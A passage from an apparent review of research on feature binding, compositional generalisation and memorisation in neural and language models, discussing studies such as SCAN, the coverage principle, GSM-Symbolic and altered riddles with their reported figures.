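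In a compositional code, a red L should be somewhat similar to a red T and to a green L, and less similar to a green T. In a conjunctive code, it should be equally unlike all three. Haputhanthri and colleagues correlated the similarities between the model's representations with each of these ideal patterns, and repeated the analysis on two other models, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3.

The two ideal patterns overlap because each combination is identical to itself in both. If the compositional pattern assigns 1 to identical combinations, 0.5 to those sharing one feature and 0 to the rest, the correlation between the two patterns across all 256 cells of the 16-by-16 grid is 0.63. The last two rows of the table use this calculation.

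| Code | Correlation with compositional pattern | Correlation with conjunctive pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Perfectly compositional code | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Perfectly conjunctive code | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Qwen2.5-VL's correlation of 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern alone is therefore not evidence that its code is partly conjunctive. Gemma 3 shows the same tendency, but neither pattern fits it well.

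The result counts against a strict conjunctive code in Qwen2.5-VL, but not against every kind of memorisation. The nearest-pair system in the world of coloured shapes stores whole pictures and returns the closest match, yet it would also treat a green star and a green circle as similar. Each picture contained only one letter, so the analysis could not show how the model handles several objects at once.

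Haputhanthri and colleagues used pictures of 50 objects and measured the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each part of the input contributes to a neural network's next computation. One object was the target. Of the other objects, called distractors, about a third shared the target's colour, a third its shape and a third neither. Attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

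The researchers interpret this as interference between overlapping codes. The result fits that account, but a good searcher would also concentrate on objects that share the target's colour. The measurement does not show that the extra attention caused wrong answers.

### Training a model to point

If people solve the binding problem by attending to objects one at a time, a model might benefit from doing the same. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied Molmo, a model trained to write each object's coordinates before answering. Nobody had trained its internal attention to follow the objects, but as it wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention concentrated on the corresponding object. The match was closest in the nineteenth layer.

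To test whether this attention affected the output, the researchers inserted the attention pattern for one object when the model was about to write the coordinates of another. This shifted the model towards the first object's coordinates. The effect was strongest in the same layer and came from a small group of attention heads, the components that direct attention within a layer. The researchers named this group search heads.

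The model also kept track of its progress. When the researchers inserted the attention pattern for a later object, the model skipped to that object and continued from there. When they inserted the pattern for an object it had already counted, it carried on with the remaining objects instead of starting again from that one.

Qwen2.5-VL had similar heads. Preventing even a few of them from attending to the image greatly reduced accuracy, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads had little effect. The researchers identified these heads from only 13 images, but the comparison with random heads is good evidence that the identified heads matter for the task.

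Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on pictures of 50 coloured letters. One learned to answer directly whether a target was present, while the other learned to write each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. Training pictures contained at most one target. Both versions were almost perfect on test pictures with one target, but only the version that listed the objects first remained accurate when there were more.

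More targets should make the search easier, so the direct version must have learned something other than a general search. It may have learned to look for an odd one out, which would work with one target among 49 distractors but fail when all 50 objects are targets. The pointing version's success also calls for some caution, because every test condition the researchers list contained a target, so a tendency to answer yes would have raised its score.

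The test targets were ten colour and letter combinations that had not been targets in training. Some had appeared as distractors, so they were not all strictly held out. A blue F, for instance, was a distractor in a training example. The direct version scored near-perfectly with one target, which shows that it could handle these changes of role. It failed because the number of targets changed, so a test that varied only the combinations would have missed the failure.

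The difference was larger for counting. After training on pictures with up to 10 objects, the direct version fell to 0% on larger counts, while the pointing version generalised well to counts of 11 to 15. This may have little to do with binding, because the pointing version numbered the objects as it listed them and could take its answer from the last number. The direct version had never given an answer above 10 in training.

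The researchers tested two control versions. One kept the numbering and descriptions but replaced the coordinates with dots, and the other put the coordinates after each description. Neither worked as well as giving the coordinates first, so location seems to contribute something beyond a running count.

Pointing also shifted the model's attention from distractors towards the target. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that it eliminates binding errors, a strong claim to base mainly on overall accuracy. On photographs, both versions performed poorly even on counts in the training range, though the pointing version generalised better to larger ones. The method also needs training examples with the coordinates of every object, so the researchers doubt that it would be practical for a broad range of tasks.

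### Comparing models with people

Newer models have largely overcome the accuracy problem that Campbell and colleagues found, at least in simple displays. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o scored 50%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 98%.

Such high accuracy makes it hard to compare easy and difficult searches. Wick therefore counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that some models produce before their final answer, as a substitute for response time. GPT-5.5 produced about five more tokens for each extra letter in the conjunction search when the target was present, and almost no more in the single-feature search. Human response times in an existing set of about 76,000 trials showed the same general pattern.

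People need more time per item to establish that a target is absent than to find one that is present, but GPT-5.5's token count rose more steeply with the number of items when the target was present. Wick treats this reversal as evidence that the model was not checking every item in the way people do. In a second task, with a black T among black Ls, the token count rose more steeply when the target was absent, as search time does for people, so the reversal may depend on the display.

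| Search | Slope, target present | Slope, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| People, conjunction search | 9.2 milliseconds | 25.7 milliseconds |
| GPT-5.5, red T among red Ls and black Ts | 4.98 tokens | 2.94 tokens |
| GPT-5.5, black T among black Ls | 3.8 tokens | 12.5 tokens |

Tokens are an imperfect measure of time because a model's training affects how much it writes. Claude Opus 4.8 controlled its own reasoning length and typically used only about five tokens in the coloured-letter searches, so its token counts revealed little about how it searched. Its difficulty showed only as errors in another task, which was to detect whether any tilted bar was present among vertical ones. When there was none, it answered correctly on only 51 of 100 trials. GPT-5.5 made no errors on that task but used more tokens.

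In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) compared 1,250 people with three small Google models, run without extended reasoning, on the same images. The target was a solid yellow square or cube among 3 to 255 other objects. Across 18 types of display, the models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's error rates. The correlation with people's response times was 0.91.

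People and models can produce similar rankings by different methods, and one pair of conditions suggests that they do. The first condition contained yellow circles and blue squares. The second also contained blue circles, with the total number of objects unchanged. The second was easier for people and harder for the models. In the 128-object displays, the largest that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, the change reduced the number of yellow objects from 65 to 43. People could ignore everything blue and check the rest, but the models apparently did not do this.

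The models also showed strong biases towards one answer. In the hardest three-dimensional displays, they missed up to 79% of targets but were almost always right when there was no target, as expected of a model that usually answers "absent". Even when a single feature, the lack of surface texture, distinguished the target from the other objects, the models missed it about half the time in displays of 256 objects. High error rates in search are therefore not enough to identify a binding failure.

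### What a binding error reveals

A model that sees a green X and a yellow triangle but reports a yellow X has represented yellow and X well enough to combine them, though it combined them wrongly. A table of stored combinations would not be particularly likely to produce this error. A model can therefore fail a test of new combinations because its compositional code binds features poorly, not necessarily because it relies on memorised patterns.

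To infer that a model has swapped features between objects, a tester has to check whether the wrong features it reported came from other objects in the same picture. A yes-or-no answer in a search task does not show which object the model identified, and a total count of mistakes in a description does not separate swapped features from other errors.

Suppose a picture from the 20-by-20 world shows a red square, a green circle and a blue star, and a model misnames the red square but gets one of its features right. There are 38 possible errors of this kind: red with any of 19 wrong shapes, or square with any of 19 wrong colours. Only four of them (red circle, red star, green square and blue square) take the wrong feature from another object in the picture. If the model confused the red square with similar stored pictures at random, about 11% of these errors would include another object's feature.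 A much higher share would suggest that features had moved between objects.

Even that would show only that the model can separate those features, not that it can handle every new combination of them or that it uses the same code in other tasks. A lack of binding errors also doesn't show that a model has a conjunctive code, because it could equally have a compositional code and a good method of attending to objects in turn, as the pointing model seems to.

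Testing a model on the same object alone and among others can help to show why it fails. If the model recognises a green star by itself but not among green circles and red stars, binding is the likely problem. If it fails on the star alone, it may never have learned to combine that colour and shape. Keeping the number of objects constant while changing how many features they share would then help to distinguish errors caused by shared features from those caused by the number of objects.

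Familiar objects are poorly suited to testing binding because a model might substitute recall for it. The model might correctly report a yellow banana and a red strawberry because it has learned their usual colours, even if it cannot tell which colour belongs to which object in the picture. Arbitrary pairings, such as a purple E and a grey L, make this substitution much less likely.

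## What counts as compositional generalisation

A model that correctly names a purple E has joined two features in one object. Understanding a sentence takes more, because word order can change the meaning, as in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Philosophers and linguists argued about what such combinations require long before language models existed, and many current tests draw on that argument.

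### The systematicity argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the view that the mind works like a neural network. Their argument has four premises:

1. People's abilities to understand different sentences are connected. In Fodor's example, which *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) recounts, anyone who knows the rules for understanding "John loves Mary" must also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity.
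2. A stored list of whole sentences and their meanings, like a phrase book, would not connect them. Someone could have the entry for one sentence and lack the entry for the other.
3. People must therefore build the meaning of a sentence from its parts, using rules that apply to any parts of the right kind.
4. Neural networks learn associations and do not acquire rules of this kind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks are not plausible models of the mind. A network that happened to understand both sentences would not refute this conclusion, because a phrase book with entries for both would perform as well. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) quotes a definition in which the two abilities must be "intrinsically connected", so one has to follow from the other because of how the system works.

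Connectionists mostly disputed the fourth premise. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed that a network could multiply the code for each word by a code for its role. John the lover and John the loved would then have different codes, and the same operation would work for any name. Other researchers trained networks and tested them on new combinations, with mixed results according to *Jump to better conclusions* (2018). In a 1998 study, networks did not always generalise to new pairs of items, but two later studies found systematic behaviour in networks that predicted words.

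Hupkes and colleagues question the contrast with a phrase book, arguing that any model that succeeds outside its training examples must have learned some parts and some way to recombine them, so the useful question is whether those are the right parts and rules. This gives too much credit to success on new examples, because a system could also answer a new sentence correctly by returning the stored answer to an old sentence with the same meaning.

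### Five tests of composition

Compositionality usually means that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Hupkes and colleagues point out that a system can trivially satisfy this definition by treating every sentence as a single part. They therefore devised five more specific tests and applied them to networks that had learned an artificial language of instructions for editing strings. In this language, "repeat A B C" produces A B C A B C.

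- Systematicity is the ability to combine known parts in new ways. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" should also understand "brown cat". The training data must contain both words but never together.
- Productivity is the ability to handle greater length. A model that has learned short instructions receives a longer one, for example to reverse a string, repeat the result and then swap two of its letters.
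- Substitutivity concerns synonyms. If the language has a second word for "repeat", replacing one with the other should not change the output. In the harder version, the second word appears only in very short instructions, so the model has to learn from the outputs that the two words mean the same.
- Localism concerns whether a model works out the inner parts first. The value of 14 − (2 + 3) stays the same if 5 replaces the bracket. The researchers compare a model's normal answer with the one it gives when they force it to process each part separately.
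- Overgeneralisation means applying a rule where it does not hold, as children do when they say "goed" instead of "went". The researchers put exceptions in the training data and watch whether the model applies the general rule to them before it learns the correct answers.

A model can fail some of these tests for good reasons. Ordinary language is not always local, because context can change what a phrase means. The overgeneralisation test counts a wrong answer as evidence that a model has learned a rule, but an adult who always says "went" rather than "goed" also knows the rule for regular verbs. Passing one test is also weak evidence that a model would pass the others.

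Researchers still use this framework. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) applies four of the five tests and omits localism, because its models process the relevant sentences locally by design.

### SCAN and the word "jump"

The best-known experiment on systematicity in neural networks is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). SCAN pairs 20,910 commands with the actions that carry them out. "Jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump, "jump twice" becomes two jumps, and "jump around left" becomes four left turns, each followed by a jump. Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent network, which read a command one word at a time, and divided the commands between training and testing in several ways.

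| Commands in the test | Best network for that test | Best network overall |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of all commands | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| Longer commands with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| Longer commands with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% | 0.08% |

On the random split, the best overall network got about 93% of the new commands right after training on only 4% of the commands, about 840.

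The random split cannot show whether a network understands "twice" or "around", because a system could score 100% by storing every clause whole and learning only how to join them. A SCAN command consists of one clause, such as "jump around left twice", or two clauses joined by "and" or "after". There are 102 possible clauses, which gives 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni report that even when training included just 2% of the commands, every clause in the test also appeared in training, eight times on average.

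The system of stored clauses would fail most of the "jump" test, because training includes only one of the 21 clauses that contain "jump", the bare word itself. The system could handle commands such as "jump and run twice", but no command with "jump twice". It would get 326 of the 7,706 test commands right, or about 4%. The networks did even worse. In a typical run, the best overall network got only two commands right, and both joined a bare "jump" to a familiar clause.

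"Turn left" was much easier because its action also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks could learn how a left turn fits into a longer sequence. The action for "jump" appeared in no other answers, and the networks' internal representation of "jump" was not similar to that of any other command. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, the representation of "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to that of "look", while the closest match to "jump" reached only 0.15.

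The test may be unfair, because nothing in the training data shows that "jump" combines with other words. A learner that treated "jump" only as a complete command would fit the data perfectly. Lake and Baroni concede that networks may need some evidence that jumping is like walking, so they added longer commands with "jump" to the training data. With eight of these, the best network's accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it rose to 88.4%. A system that had a general rule for "twice" should not have needed so many examples.

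On the length split, some networks stopped too early, but this explains only part of the failure. When the researchers told the best network how many actions to produce, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

### Teaching a network to generalise

Later work tried to separate the effect of an unfamiliar word from that of an unfamiliar combination. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tests networks on commands such as "jump around right" after they have met every word in other longer commands. Hupkes and colleagues report that it found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation, but not enough for the paper to conclude that the networks learned compositionally. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports much better results on the "jump" split from a network that processes sentence structure and word meaning separately.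 That design supplies part of the solution in advance, so the results are weaker evidence about what an ordinary network can learn.

Lake and Baroni had suggested training a network on many small learning problems with similar rules, so that it would practise generalising. *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023) tested this with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The meanings of words changed from one training problem to the next, so the network had to infer them from a few examples each time. It performed about as well as people on tasks with invented words, made some of the same kinds of error, and solved the "jump" problem almost perfectly. It still failed on longer sequences.

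This result makes the fourth premise of the systematicity argument hard to defend as a claim about what networks can learn. But defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that networks do not naturally have the connection between abilities, and that the special training supplied it. The result also does not show whether language models acquire the same skill from ordinary text.

### New combinations that do an old job

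A combination that never appeared in training may still not test compositional generalisation. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply several functions to a string of letters in sequence. One function sorts the letters and another returns the most frequent letter. Sorting does not change which letter is most frequent, so the two functions give the same result in either order. A model that has learned one order can answer the other by treating both orders as the same operation.

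To remove this shortcut, the researchers used six random one-to-one codes, each of which replaces every letter with another. No two sequences of these codes had the same effect. Models trained only on final answers scored 0% on new sequences of two to six codes, while models trained to write each intermediate result were nearly perfect. When the researchers padded the sequences with a function that does nothing, the answer-only models also became nearly perfect, because many "new" sequences now differed from those in training only in the position of that function.

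The result can therefore depend on how strictly a tester defines "new". Using a more varied set of functions, Pruthi and colleagues first treated two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same output for at least 1% of inputs. Answer-only models scored 4% when none of the test sequences had an equivalent in training and 70% when all of them did. When the researchers raised the threshold to 95%, accuracy on sequences classed as having no equivalent in training rose from 4% to 84%, because many of these sequences closely resembled trained ones.

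Pruthi and colleagues propose counting a combination as new only if it maps inputs to outputs in a way that no trained combination does. This is a sensible rule for a test. A model that really composes will also answer sequences equivalent to trained ones correctly, but success on those sequences doesn't show whether a model composes.

### The coverage principle

Models can also exploit equivalent fragments inside a problem. Dziri and colleagues, in *Faith and Fate* (2023), found that transformers solved multi-step problems by matching pieces of the calculation to pieces seen in training. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, note that this finding did not explain when and why such matching occurs, and set out to define its exact limits. They later revised the paper under the title *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*.

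The basic task has two steps. The first turns two symbols into an intermediate result, and the second combines that result with a third symbol to give the output. The learner sees only the three symbols and the output. In the small example below, the first symbol is A or B, the second is 1 or 2 and the third is p or q.

| Input | Hidden intermediate result | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1p | u | 7 | Trained |
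| B2p | u | 7 | Trained |
| A1q | u | 4 | Trained |
| A2q | v | 9 | Trained |
| B1p | v | 5 | Trained |
| B2q | u | 4 | New, covered |
| B1q | v | 9 | New, not covered |
| A2p | v | 5 | New, not covered |

In training, A1p and B2p both give 7, and no other example contradicts the idea that A1 and B2 are interchangeable. To answer B2q, the learner can replace B2 with A1 and return 4, the output it saw for A1q. This answer is correct, and the learner doesn't need to know that there is an intermediate result.

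The same method fails for B1q, even though training included both of the steps it needs. B1 produced v in B1p, and v was combined with q in A2q. But A2 and B1 never appear before the same third symbol, so the learner has no evidence that they are interchangeable. No other replacement leads from B1q to a trained input either. If training also included A2p, with the answer 5, the learner could match A2 with B1 and reach the right answer for B1q, which is 9.

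Chang and colleagues generalise this by calling two fragments functionally *k*-equivalent if they share at least *k* contexts in the training data and give the same output in every context they share. An input is in the *k*-coverage of the data if a chain of replacements, each swapping one fragment for an equivalent one, connects it to a trained input. The example uses *k* = 1. With *k* = 2, A1 and B2 would have to give the same output before both p and q, so B2q would already need to be in the training data.

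According to the coverage principle, if a learner can generalise only by replacing equivalent fragments, the training data does not constrain its answers outside this coverage. This follows almost directly from the definitions. A learner with another source of information can go further. If it knew that the example had only two intermediate results, it could infer that A2 and B1 share the same one, because each behaves differently from A1. It would then answer 9 for B1q without further data. Chang and colleagues name two other routes beyond coverage. A learner can use a general property of a function, such as giving the same output whatever the order of its inputs, or reuse one operation at several steps.

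They trained transformers on larger versions of the task, with 50 symbols and random tables for both steps. With 5,000 training examples, every test input whose individual steps appeared in training was covered at *k* = 1, but one shared context was not enough in practice. A model trained on 10,000 examples became accurate much sooner on test inputs with more supporting contexts, while those with few remained difficult even after long training. The model also came to represent fragments with the same intermediate result similarly, and more so where the evidence was stronger.

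Accuracy outside the coverage stayed at 2%, the level of chance. This supports the principle less than it appears to, because those inputs needed at least one table entry that never occurred in training. The tables were random, so even a model that composed perfectly could only have guessed. A more informative test would use inputs like B1q, whose steps all occurred in training but whose fragments never shared a context.

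### How much data two steps need

For a vocabulary of *n* symbols, Chang and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind needs roughly the following number of training examples to master the two-step task, ignoring logarithmic factors:

*N* ≈ *n*^(2.5 − 0.5/*k*)

If the learner needs only one shared context, the data required grows as *n*², where *n* is the vocabulary size. If it needs two, the data required grows as *n*^2.25, and the exponent approaches 2.5 as the number of contexts increases. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the vocabulary multiplied the data needed by almost five. The exponent hardly changed between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights, which suggests that a larger model of the same kind would not solve the problem.

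Matching fragments accounts for only the part of the exponent above 2. Each random table has *n*² entries, and a training example uses only one entry from each, so any learner would need on the order of *n*² examples to cover them all. Matching still needs far fewer examples than storing every case, because the number of possible inputs grows as *n*³.

Fragment matching has a different problem when one symbol affects the answer twice. Suppose a parcel's weight and destination country determine its price class, and the class, the delivery speed and the country's customs charge determine the final price. Two parcels in the same class are then interchangeable only if they are going to the same country. On a task with this structure, models failed to generalise fully even when trained on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations. After extremely long training, one model reached 96%, but it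 still represented each intermediate result separately for each value of the repeated symbol.

Training the models to write out intermediate results reduced the data they needed. For a three-step task, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76. The difficulty with the repeated symbol shrank but did not disappear. Written steps can therefore make composition much easier to learn, but they do not guarantee that a model treats equal intermediate results as equal.

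### When memorised material supports composition

The covered input B2q is a new combination, and the learner answers it correctly by using a stored answer. Memorisation and compositional generalisation are therefore not mutually exclusive, and two experiments from 2026 show that thorough memorisation can help.

In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) first made language models memorise invented facts as strings without meaning, such as the name Angela Becker followed by an arbitrary symbol and the name Lisa Medina. They then trained the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs of names, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" A model that had learned that the symbol stood for "mother" should also be able to name Angela Becker's mother, although its training had not included that question about her.

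A model with 1.5 billion weights memorised 100 facts for each of five relations. After a single pass through 50 facts per relation with one form of question, it correctly answered 76% of questions in new wordings. For facts about authors, after eight passes through a single fact and question, the model correctly answered that form of question for all the memorised facts, and about 75% of questions in new wordings.

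More repetition in the first stage also led to better generalisation in the second. After three passes, the model recalled 48% of the author facts from the arbitrary symbol, and it later answered 35% of newly worded questions. After six passes it recalled all the facts and answered 89% of the questions, and after 20 passes it answered 98%. The improvement between three and six passes may only reflect that a model cannot retrieve what it has not learned. The further improvement by 20 passes is more interesting, because recall from the symbol was already perfect after six.

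These questions combine wordings and names in new ways, but the answer is always a stored fact. The model learned a new way to retrieve stored facts, which is a limited form of composition. It did not have to combine two facts, as it would to work out where Angela Becker's mother studied.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study a case in which the answer itself is new. Their mathematical model adds up the contributions of several features, some of which appear only once in training. Restaurant bills work the same way. If coffee costs 3, the only bill with truffles is 23 for coffee and truffles, and the only bill with caviar is 53 for coffee and caviar, then truffles cost 20 and caviar costs 50. A bill for truffles and caviar must come to 70, although nobody has ordered them together. If each bill contains a random error with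 variance σ², the price worked out for each rare item contains that error too. Zhou and colleagues prove that the expected squared error for a combination of *t* such rare features is about σ²*t*.

A learner that discarded the truffle bill as an outlier would get the new total wrong, so memorising a single case makes composition possible. However, the proof assumes the ability to compose, because a model that adds its features can always combine them once it has learned their values.

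The researchers therefore also trained neural networks to add three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest in training. A network that processed each digit separately before adding was accurate on new combinations, while one that took in all three images together did much worse. In a further test, the researchers included characters that each appeared only once in training. Networks could handle new pairs of these characters only if they had both memorised the training data and processed the images separately.

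As with chunks, the size of the stored unit matters. Memorising the value of one character helps with every sum that contains it, but memorising the SCAN clause "run twice" does not help with "jump twice".

### Asking for the rule

All these experiments depend on knowing what the model saw in training, which is rarely possible with large language models. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, avoid the problem by showing a model every case and asking it to write a program that generates them.

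In the researchers' task, each of 16 four-letter strings produces a grid of 16 cells. Each position in the string has two possible letters and controls four cells. A short rule can therefore set each group of four cells from one letter, while a longer program can list all 16 strings with their grids. By their measure, the shortest rule has a size of 40 and the full list 320.

Programs written by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, had an average size of 47 when each letter controlled one row of the grid and 318 when each letter controlled four scattered cells. The programs for scattered cells had almost no errors, but they were close to complete lookup tables. The rule was equally compositional in both cases, so the model's ability to find it, or its inclination to look for it, depended on how the parts were arranged. A complete lookup table is still a correct program, so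 a poor score may reflect a preference for the safe solution as well as a failure to see the shorter one.

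## Language tests on familiar and altered problems

A tester who can't see a language model's training data can still alter a problem that has probably appeared there many times. In a paired design, the tester scores the model on both the familiar and altered forms of the problem. A good alteration makes any memorised answer useless but leaves the problem just as easy to work out.

### What a drop in score implies

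Researchers often take a lower score on the altered problems as evidence that the model had been recalling answers to the familiar ones. The inference has three premises:

1. The model scores higher on the familiar problems than on the altered ones.
2. The altered problems are no harder for a system that works out its answers.
3. If difficulty does not explain the gap, recall does.

A tester can measure the gap directly, but the other two premises need support from three controls. The tester can make the two forms equally difficult by matching the number of steps, the size of the numbers and the length of the text. People can attempt both forms, which gives a human baseline and may reveal a difficulty the tester overlooked. The tester can also inspect the wrong answers. If a model answers an altered problem with the solution to the familiar one, recall is by far the most likely explanation.

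Suppose a model scores 92% on 100 familiar problems and 70% on their altered versions, while people score 95% and 90%. The model loses 22 points and people lose 5, so the model's loss exceeds the human loss by:

(92 − 70) − (95 − 90) = 17 points

This calculation assumes that the extra difficulty lowers the model's score by as many points as it lowers people's. Arguably, since the alteration doubled the human error rate from 5% to 10%, it should also double the model's, from 8% to 16%. Difficulty would then account for 8 of the points the model lost, leaving 14 to explain. The conclusion is much the same here, but the two methods can give very different results when people's and models' starting scores are far apart.

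The 17 points also do not measure the share of answers that the model recalled. It may have recalled many answers that it could have worked out anyway, and those would not lower its score when the problem changes.

The individual pairs are more informative than the totals. For example, the model might have solved 68 problems in both forms, 24 only in the familiar form, 2 only in the altered form and 6 in neither. The 24 are worth inspecting to see how the model got the altered version wrong. If it gave the familiar problem's answer in 18 of them, recall is a good explanation, but if its errors look like arithmetic slips, the altered problems may just have been harder.

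### Four ways to alter a problem

The implications of a drop in score depend on what the tester changed. An example problem is "Ann buys 5 boxes of 12 eggs. How many eggs does she have?", and the answer is 60.

| Alteration | Example | Correct answer | Answer from recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh problem of the same kind | A bus has 9 rows of 4 seats, and 6 seats are taken. How many are free? | 30 | None stored |
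| Changed names and numbers | Ben buys 7 boxes of 15 eggs. | 105 | 60 |
| Changed rules | Ann buys 5 boxes of 12 eggs, with all numbers in base nine. | 61 | 60 |
| Changed meaning, familiar wording | Ann buys 5 empty boxes, each made for 12 eggs. | 0 | 60 |

Fresh problems and changed numbers make a memorised answer useless, but a model that has memorised the method "multiply the two numbers" still gets 105 for Ben's eggs. Changing the meaning or the rules makes the memorised method fail too. People also find base nine awkward, so a human baseline matters most when the rules change. *Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which language models did worse once the usual rules no longer applied.

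The best-known test with fresh problems is GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote over a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set than on GSM8K. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time scored about as well on both sets.

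For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Most models did worse when the numbers changed, though the strongest declined only slightly. When the researchers added an irrelevant remark to each problem, accuracy fell by up to 65%. In one example, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. That error points to a stored habit of using every number in a problem rather than a stored answer, since a model that recalled the original solution would have ignored the remark.

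Both results are for models from 2024. The closest equivalent for newer models is a Google DeepMind benchmark described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 easy questions, some with images, in families of four closely related versions. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average was 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, on a stricter measure that requires a model to succeed consistently across a family.

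Independent errors on the four questions in each family would produce most of the apparent inconsistency, so the lower figure need not mean that models recognise some versions and fail to understand the others. If a family counts as passed only when all four answers are right, and a model gets each question right 97% of the time independently of the rest, it passes 0.97⁴, or 89%, of families. At 96% accuracy per question it passes 85%, and at 98% it passes 92%.

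The benchmark has no familiar versions to compare with, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong. Its scores therefore measure performance on questions chosen to be difficult. About 73% of the remaining errors involved visual perception. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress on the benchmark over the previous six months.

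### Riddles without the trick

Riddles suit a test of changed meaning because they circulate widely online with their answers. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, three days after Friday, so no trick is needed. The researchers call these altered questions "riddle riddles".

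Nine language models answered all 60 questions ten times each, without extended reasoning. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades closely matched those of a person who checked 240 of them. In a parallel experiment, 100 adults each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit. The main analysis accepted any answer that logically solved the problem, even if it was not the intended one.

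The researchers estimated how well the models had memorised the genuine riddles by giving them the first 40% of each and asking for the rest word for word. The first column of figures shows how many riddles each model completed almost verbatim.

| | Completed almost verbatim | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
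| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| All nine models | – | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | – | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Removing the trick from the riddles lowered the models' scores by 34 points and raised people's by 30. The human results show that the altered riddles were not intrinsically harder, so difficulty does not explain the models' drop.

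The models' wrong answers suggest memorisation. Of their errors on altered riddles, 90.8% were trick answers to questions that no longer contained a trick. People tended to make the opposite mistake, and 57.6% of their errors on genuine riddles came from reading the question too literally. A trick answer is weaker evidence that a model has memorised a particular riddle than the original riddle's own answer would be. A model could produce a new trick answer because the question sounds like a riddle, which would mean it had memorised what riddles are like but not necessarily that riddle.

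The completion test helps to separate these possibilities. Across the nine models, the share of riddles completed almost verbatim had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on genuine riddles. This alone does not establish recall, because a more capable model might both remember more text and solve more riddles. But general ability should also help with altered riddles, and the corresponding correlation for those, calculated from the table, is about −0.4. That figure is very uncertain with only nine models.

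Comparing individual riddles gives firmer evidence. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the genuine version and the less likely to solve the altered one. Each standard deviation of better reproduction multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the genuine riddle and by 0.76 on the altered one. An even chance of solving an altered riddle would therefore fall to about 43% with one standard deviation of better reproduction.

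Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It completed as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the altered ones, while Opus solved 35%. It looked for a trick in only about 3% of them. A model can therefore have a riddle memorised without the memorised version determining its answer, and a test of memorisation alone would not have shown the difference between these two models.

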